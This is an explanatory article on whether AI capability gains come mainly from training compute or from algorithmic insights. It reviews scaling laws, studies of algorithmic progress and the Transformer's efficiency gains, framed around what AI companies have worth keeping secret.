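# Is AI Progress Driven by Scale or by Conceptual Insights, and What Does the Answer Mean for Secrecy and Espionage?

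## What does it mean to say that AI progress comes from scale or from insight?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce errors. AI systems become more capable each year, and researchers disagree about the main cause. Some mainly credit scale, meaning that developers train larger networks on more data with more computing power. Others mainly credit conceptual insight, meaning a new idea, short enough to state in a few pages, that changes what people can build or how cheaply they can build it.

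The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies keep parts of their work secret, and rivals at home and abroad have reasons to want those secrets. How much a rival gains from a secret depends on what made the company's system good.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Scale means the compute used to train a model, together with the size of the model and the quantity of training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb for language models: C = 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A developer with a bigger budget can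 spend it on a larger model, more text, or both. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. According to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rule implies roughly 300 billion tokens of text.

Researchers judge the result using benchmarks and loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, often multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks measure something close to what users care about, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, warns that developers can tune a model to do well on them without making it equally good at real work. Loss is a more basic measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually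 came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Loss falls with compute in a strikingly regular way, and a scaling law describes the curve:

L = L0 + a·C^(-b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since even a perfect predictor cannot know what a writer will put next. The constant a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. For the GPT-3 family, Branwen uses a version with L0 at zero, a = 2.57 and b = 0.048, with C in petaflop/s-days. That gives GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, and a model with a thousand times more compute a loss of about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about a tenth, so each further cut of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last. The law predicts loss, but not which abilities come with it. Branwen asked what a further fall of 30% would bring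 and answered, "I don't know."

### Effective compute, and gains that grow

A better method reaches the same loss with less compute. The size of that saving is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Researchers then define effective compute as

E = A × C

where C is the compute a developer really spends and A is the efficiency gain over some baseline method. If a new method halves the compute needed, A doubles, and a budget of 10^22 FLOP does what 2 × 10^22 did before. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the same thing in money. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, imagines a model that cost $10 million and solves 40% of a set of coding tasks; after a twofold gain the same score costs $5 million. He reports that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes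 of 2×, and once in a while of 10×. They do not pocket the savings. A more capable model is worth so much to them that they put the money into a bigger training run, and as a result A and C tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them did the work.

Algorithmic progress is the rise of A over time or, equivalently, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's later model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. Catch-up progress happens behind the frontier, as it takes fewer resources to reach a capability that a leader already has.

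So far we have treated A as a single number, which hides an important difference. Suppose a new method needs half the compute of an old one at 10^20 FLOP. The gain might stay at 2× whatever the size of the training run, or it might grow with size.

| Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | New method, gain fixed at 2× | New method, gain doubling with each tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |
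| 10^21 | 5 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 | 1.25 × 10^21 |

In the scaling law, a fixed gain changes a but not b, which shifts the curve sideways on a graph with logarithmic axes. A gain that grows with compute usually means a larger b, which makes the curve steeper. An improvement whose gain changes with the amount of compute is called a scale-dependent innovation.

The best-documented case is the Transformer's replacement of the LSTM. The LSTM is an older network design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the tokens in a passage directly to one another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of small sizes on the same text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to come within 3.4 of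 the loss floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. The fitted values of b were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. For two such curves with a common floor, the gain grows as C^(1 - 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9, close to the doubling in the table's last column. The models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, so applying the trend to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

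The same experiments also produced gains of the fixed kind. A newer activation function (the formula each unit of the network applies to its input) gave a 1.17× gain. When Gundlach and colleagues undid this and three other post-2017 refinements together, b hardly changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

Scale-dependent innovations make the two accounts of progress hard to separate. An idea from 2017 can keep producing larger gains for years as budgets grow, even if nobody has another idea. Whether to credit those gains to the idea or the budget is therefore partly a matter of convention.

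### Scale and insight in their advocates' words

The classic case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), which concludes from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern largely to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which makes far more of it available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.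 He argues that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but that the benefit levels off and the built-in knowledge eventually hinders further progress.

Sutton objects to building people's own understanding of chess, speech or vision into machines by hand. He is not arguing against ideas in general, since search and learning, the two methods he recommends, are themselves ideas.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the bolder claim a year later, after GPT-3 appeared. That model was 117 times larger than its predecessor and used much the same design, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had built into it. The strong scaling hypothesis, as Branwen states it, holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen set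 this against a "weak" version and attributed it to the laboratory DeepMind: general intelligence requires researchers to "find the right algorithms" piece by piece, and compute mainly helps them in the hunt. (This is a critic's reading of DeepMind in 2020, not the company's own account of itself.)

Even the strong version requires somebody to find a design that scales. Branwen played this down. He guessed that recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked too, and that the advantage of Transformers was mostly efficiency. Given the measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, that advantage matters more than it seems to. If the efficiency gap widens with compute, the choice of design determines what a given budget can achieve, and a large enough gap limits what anyone can build in practice.

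The opposite view, which no single essay defines, is that a few discrete ideas open each new stage of the field, and scaling then shows how valuable each idea is. Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored the 2012 AlexNet paper that helped start the boom in neural networks and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, has attached dates to this view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with another age of research from 2026, all give or take a few years.

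Amodei, who belongs to the scale camp, describes something similar, which he calls shifting the paradigm. Until 2023 developers mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning to produce long chains of written reasoning. In this stage a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens what succeeds. Scaling a new stage is cheap at first. Early on, he wrote, spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this one was enough for huge gains.

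Sutton now seems closer to the insight side, at least on language models. In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei. The objection is that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, and custom-built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet. On this view, developers are scaling the wrong thing. Patel said his paraphrase might not match what Sutton thinks, but it is consistent with Sutton's 2019 essay, which praised general methods and did not claim that any particular network was general enough.

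So the two camps agree on more than their slogans imply. Both accept that some idea had to come first and that scale made it successful. They disagree about how many more such ideas the field needs.

### Data and engineering

Better data and patient engineering improve models, but they are neither scale nor insight. Amodei's version of the scaling hypothesis includes such factors. In a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. As he recalled the list for Patel, it had seven items: raw compute; the quantity of data; the quality and breadth of data; how long training runs; an objective that can keep scaling; and two items about numerical stability, which keep the values inside the network under control. Compute is one of the seven, and several of the others need little compute and involve no major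 insight.

In 2019 a typical public training set was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 there was UltraFineWeb, which draws on far broader scrapes of the web and filters them with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. Patel and Han treat better data as a source of progress separate from both compute and model design. Most accounts instead measure compute and call all the remaining improvement algorithmic progress, including any that came from better data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that this makes the label misleading, and Epoch AI concedes that it is probably a misnomer.

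Distillation complicates the accounting of compute. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model acquires some of the old one's abilities. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI cites, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

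Engineering is even harder to classify as scale or insight. As networks and clusters of chips grow, the signals that guide training become too large or too small, memory runs out, and communication between chips becomes the bottleneck. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model design has pushed back these limits and so made larger amounts of compute usable. Other advances shorten training without changing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is true of FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the Transformer's central calculation. A does not properly measure any of this engineering, but C would have stopped rising without it. A historian who looked only at E = A × C would therefore credit the progress to spending.

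### Four forms in which a developer holds a capability

Wherever a capability comes from, its developer holds it in some concrete form, and anyone who wants to take it has to take it in that form.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored as a file. Branwen estimates that GPT-3's weights took up 500 to 800 gigabytes, which fits on ordinary hard drives. Anyone with the file and the hardware to run it has the model's capabilities immediately, without needing to understand how the developer produced it. But the file does not contain instructions for training the next model.

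Some ideas can be stated in a sentence. According to Gundlach and colleagues, researchers found in 2022 that a developer with more compute should increase the size of the network and the amount of training text in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice had put more weight on network size. This finding is more valuable for larger training runs. The fact that something works is even shorter to state. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it was possible to build one.

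Engineering know-how is detailed practical knowledge, such as code, settings and procedures, that people can write down but that is long and specific. When Patel and Han rebuilt older public recipes for comparison, they had to find the best learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) at several model sizes and fit a formula to estimate it for the others. Their reconstruction of GPT-3's recipe was still unstable on one of the datasets. Branwen, though confident in scale, warned readers to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes" to repeat such work.

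Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea central to the study of science. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the spies in the American atomic bomb programme and their lessons for AI, gives research "taste" as its main example. In a description it takes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a student proposes a problem and the adviser's face shows in a split second whether it is worth pursuing. The adviser has weighed the problem's importance, difficulty and history, but could not give the student a rule for making the same judgement.

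These forms leave an organization in different ways. Weights leave in one large copy, an idea in a conversation, know-how in thousands of pages, and judgement mostly when people change jobs. Someone guarding a lead has to know which of these it depends on, or they will protect the wrong thing. A thief has to know which to steal, and a stolen method may be of little use without the compute to run it.

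## How much of the improvement does scale explain?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Across all the models, differences in training compute explain about a third of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. This result is easily confused with another from the same equation, the share of the best model's score that compute accounts for: 77% at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

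### The regression

Suppose a model answers a share y of the questions correctly, after a correction for lucky guesses. Its log-odds are ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 0.8 for 69% and 2.2 for 90%. Scores flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%, whereas log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The three authors, who work at MIT, therefore fitted this equation:

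log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

C is training compute, or 6 × N × D. The period effect captures whatever made all the models of one period better than earlier models trained with the same compute, and the authors take it as a measure of progress shared across the field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is a fixed advantage for each of ten main developers, measured against a group of small ones. The model effect is whatever remains.

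Tenfold compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other effect by 0.789 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent increase in compute. The period effect between the first and last periods is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. The improvement in methods between those periods would raise a 50% score to about 67%, slightly less than tenfold compute would.

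Developers vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much as they do. Models from the same developer also differ in efficiency. Even after the equation accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

The 7.5× estimate is less reliable than it looks. Nearly all of the gain had arrived by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and the last period added almost nothing. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from the main developers, the period effect shrank to 0.307 (standard error 0.230), or about 2.2×, which could be due to chance. Some of the 7.5× may therefore come from small developers adopting methods that the leaders already had.

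### Why a third and 88% can both be right

Models released in the same months benefit equally from shared progress, so it can't explain the differences between them. This is why it explains only about 7% of the variation across the 809 models, however useful it was. Compute explains 32%, the developer effects 14% and the model effects 47%. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Among the main developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%.

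The frontier figures come from comparing just two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period, at 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best in the last, at 84.6%. Their scores differ by 2.5 log-odds. Compute contributes +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer effect +0.3 and the model effect −1.3. The model effect is negative because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for its compute and GPT-4.5 rather badly. On these numbers, compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5's. Compute contributes so much because GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much of it as Llama 2 70B, by Mertens and colleagues' estimate.

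The 77% and 88% are shares of each model's whole score, so they depend on the baseline from which the score is measured. Measuring from a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used, gives the published percentages. A higher baseline would lower both.

### The compute figure for GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP (10^27.6), well above other estimates. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10^27 FLOP as the compute GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, and GPT-4.5 came half a generation before GPT-5.

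The hardware also limits how much computation GPT-4.5's training could have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. At that rate, 100,000 chips running without a pause for 165 days would perform 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about a third of the figure in the study. Real training runs achieve well under half of the peak rate. At 40% of peak, Epoch AI's estimates of chips and days give a range of roughly 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 operations.

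If GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it used nearly 400 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With the coefficient unchanged, that increase would account for about 2.0 of the 2.5 log-odds gain, so scale would still explain about four-fifths of the improvement. But scale's share of GPT-4.5's score would fall from 88% to about 78%, nearly eliminating the apparent rise from 77%. Mertens and colleagues read that rise as a sign that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute.

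The estimate of scale's contribution also depends on the starting model. Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the sample, but OpenAI had already released a better one, GPT-4, which Epoch AI counts among the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compute grew at most thirtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. That growth accounts for at most 1.2 log-odds of improvement, compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

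Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for closed models, taken from the website LifeArchitect.ai, are very uncertain, and in an appendix they repeat the analysis without those models. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and compute is still the largest contributor, at +1.5 log-odds. This check has problems too. Its contributions add up to 1.2, but the total printed beneath them is 2.5, and the gap calculated from the two scores is 1.8.

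It also puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula 6 × N × D gives that answer if N includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model built on V3, as 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.) If DeepSeek-V3 used about that much, it had only four or five times Llama 2 70B's compute, and scale would supply about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds, less than a third.

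So compute explains much of the improvement, but the estimate of "80–90% at the frontier" relies on figures that are probably too high and on a comparison that starts from a fairly small model.

### What the compute and developer terms absorb

The regression treats each developer's advantage as fixed for the whole period. But a leading company's methods tend to improve in the same years that its budget grows, so the regression would tend to attribute gains from better methods to the budget, making scale look more important than it was.

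The regression's estimates are imprecise for the companies with the most valuable secrets. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805, or about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but its standard error is 0.692. The range within one standard error runs from about 1.4× to about 80×. Anthropic's and xAI's estimates are just as imprecise. Mertens and colleagues have good evidence that developers differ, but not that the frontier companies in particular have little secret sauce.

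The large developer effects may also partly reflect the use of teacher models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the things a developer effect can contain, but they count only the compute used to train the student model. This probably explains much of Microsoft's 60× effect, since its Phi models learned largely from text written by other models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which sets an efficiency record in the study, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, retrained on that model's outputs, so a rival who learned Nvidia's method would still need the larger model.

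Compute has a smaller estimated effect among large models. For the 61 models from main developers with above-median compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.467 log-odds, while the period effect is 0.799, equivalent to about 51 times as much compute. If this slope holds at the frontier and GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compute accounts for about 1.2 of the 2.5 log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or just under half. But the sample is small, and lower compute figures for the closed models would probably make the slope steeper again, so this estimate of compute's share is closer to a lower bound than a best estimate.

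Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025, before models trained to reason at length had spread, and they left out the ten such models they had, including OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation while answering, which training compute doesn't include. When they added the ten models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, but it was still the largest factor.

### Estimates from trends over time

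Other researchers estimate how fast A, the efficiency of methods and data, has risen across the field over several years. The main reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. It extended the scaling law for loss so that effective model size and effective data quantity each grow by a constant percentage a year, then fitted those rates. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of a little under 3× a year.

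Extended back to 2014, this rate implies that by 2023 better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, that increase accounts for somewhat under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also compared particular pairs of models and found that scale contributed between 60% and 95% of the improvement. Its share was larger in the later pairs, rising from about 81% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to about 93% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. These figures cover pretraining only.

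The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that the resulting error may not average out, because developers choose how much to scale after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates progress in methods. A developer with much better methods might instead win with less scaling, in which case the fit overstates progress in methods.

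Experiments that hold the method fixed point to the second error. In them, loss falls with the quantity of data with an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated rate of progress divides the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when data and quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

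Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a broader measure. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and then modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of methods and data. To estimate k they needed groups of models that share a recipe and differ in size, and only three had enough data, all from Meta's Llama line. The average was k = 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year. The three families separately gave 5×, 4× and 20×, and with statistical error included the range runs from 1× to 50×. The authors left distilled models out where they could identify them, in order to keep a teacher's compute from passing as efficiency.

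This study allows a rough division of the credit between scale and better methods and data, though Mertens and colleagues do not attempt one. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year even with no growth in compute. On the central estimates, scale supplied a little under half of the progress. Because k is uncertain, better methods and data could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so scale could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

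Dividing the improvement into shares for scale and methods may mislead, because the value of each can depend on the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Better methods raise capability in proportion as long as T is larger than A. If developers stop adding compute, capability eventually stalls at T², however good the methods become. While compute is still growing, dividing capability by compute would show methods improving steadily, which might suggest that the improvement would continue without more compute. In practice, too, better methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues find that at 10^16 FLOP all algorithmic progress together may come to only about 20×, less than the improvement in hardware, compared with 22,000× in the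 2024 extrapolation. Mertens and colleagues found that the value of each tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80 log-odds over their three periods, but the rise was within the range of chance.

In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. All are based on observations of existing models, whose compute is often unknown, and they mostly miss gains from post-training, when developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and to reason. The review's author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and warned that his guess might change from day to day. Part of his case for "several times per year" is that different approaches agree on it. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because most of the approaches infer the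 value of methods from models whose makers chose method and scale together, so they share the same weakness.

### Why catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier

The highest estimates measure a different quantity: how quickly the least compute that has sufficed for a given capability falls after someone first reaches it. MIRI's post of December 2025 groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the successive records for least compute at each level, and fits a line through them. The median fall was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was almost 60×. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

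| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× (converted from 7.5× over some 20 months) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on a combined scale | about 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | about 10× (2× to 50×) |
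| MIRI | Cheapest model at a level already reached | 16× to 60× |

The estimates for individual levels in MIRI's data range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic commenting on the post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced the high figures, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which later models could easily improve on. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stand. Later developers can tune their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The method also selects the model trained with the least compute at each level, so it tends to pick out models whose compute has been underestimated. Even so, the two made similar predictions for the next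 year, with the author expecting a twentyfold fall and the critic about a thirteenfold one.

Unlike a leader, a follower knows that the capability is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. None of this helps anyone reach a capability for the first time. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because that requires estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it. Both frontier and follower progress appear in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Shared methods improved 7.5× over the whole period, but the training compute of the smallest model from a main developer to score 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure comes from Minitron 4B, which was distilled from another model, so that model's compute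 accounts for part of the saving.

For secrecy, the catch-up rate measures how soon others can afford a capability, while the frontier rate helps indicate what better methods are worth to the leader. The figure of 60× a year is a catch-up rate, so it should not be read as the value of the leader's ideas.

### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI's 2025 models provide a test that does not depend on fitted curves. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, from September 2025, concludes that GPT-5 probably needed a smaller training run. OpenAI started from a smaller base model and put more effort into post-training. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch AI believes competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

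On the Rosetta Stone study's capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, scores 2.65. The difference is about a year of frontier progress, yet GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Under the equation of Mertens and colleagues, all of the gain would have to come from something other than scale. This is strong evidence against the view that frontier models improve only when their developers train bigger ones.

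GPT-5's smaller final training run is weaker evidence that compute had stopped mattering. GPT-5 does more computation when it answers, and OpenAI was expanding a stage of training that had until recently been small. Amodei observed that such an expansion brings large gains cheaply at first. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale post-training. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 also counts only the final run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

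## Is the rest a few large ideas, many small ones, or better data?

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 after a smaller final training run, so better methods or better data must have made up the difference. Yearly rates measure the size of such gains, not their sources. A smooth severalfold gain each year could come from hundreds of small refinements, from two or three large ideas whose benefits grow with budget, or from better training text.

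Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from known innovations and compared the total with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They credit most of the gain to two ideas: the Transformer and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data.

### The Transformer and its refinements

An LSTM's running memory has a fixed size. At each token, learned "gates" set how much of that memory to erase and how much new information to add, so information from the start of a long passage can be used later only if it survives every update in between. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available. At each position, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from it in proportion, so a name in the first line can directly affect a prediction hundreds of words later.

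Developers have changed many parts of the Transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes with ablations, experiments that restore an older version of one part and leave everything else unchanged. Using a model with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of marking each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Normalisation keeps the signals inside the network in a workable range, and applying it before each block of the network instead of after gave a 1.87× reduction. A better optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) gave 1.67×. The schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

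Multiplying the gains from individual refinements overstates their combined effect. The separate gains from four of the refinements multiply to 3.55×, but when the team put all four old parts back at once, the older design needed only 1.33 times as much compute. For the whole step from the LSTM to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts from the same period work better together, so an old part does worse in a new network than it did in an old one. The 1.33× figure is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7×.

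The gain from the refinements did not grow with scale, unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which rose from 7.9× to 29× as the Transformer's compute grew nearly thirtyfold.

### How the total of 3,360× divides

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, the innovations give a combined gain of about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

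| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two large ideas supply 3.12 of the 3.53, which is 88%.

Finding a better balance between model size and training data is an unusual kind of innovation because it leaves the network's design unchanged. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Under the team's formula, ten times the compute would go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found that both should grow by about the same factor, which is roughly 3.2 for ten times the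 compute. Later work found that Kaplan's team erred mainly because it used small test models and left some parameters out of its count.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula under which the correction was worth almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18× at 10^24 FLOP. These values assume that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, but for many models, outsiders don't know whether they had.

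Less of the 2.6× for "everything else" was measured than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues attributed about 2× to mixture-of-experts designs, a figure they took from earlier papers and did not test. The refinements they did test contribute the remaining 1.3×. They left out better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and better data because they thought the published estimates were too uncertain.

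### Testing the extrapolation

The experiments behind the 352× figure used little compute. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip two generations older than those that trained GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed an earlier version of the work and objected that it was "heroically extrapolating" to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs.

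The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further than that. The gain is the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer, divided by the compute the Transformer used. Multiplying 1.3 × 10^22 by 352 and by 3.7 puts the LSTM's training compute at about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, at least seven orders of magnitude more than the team used to train any LSTM.

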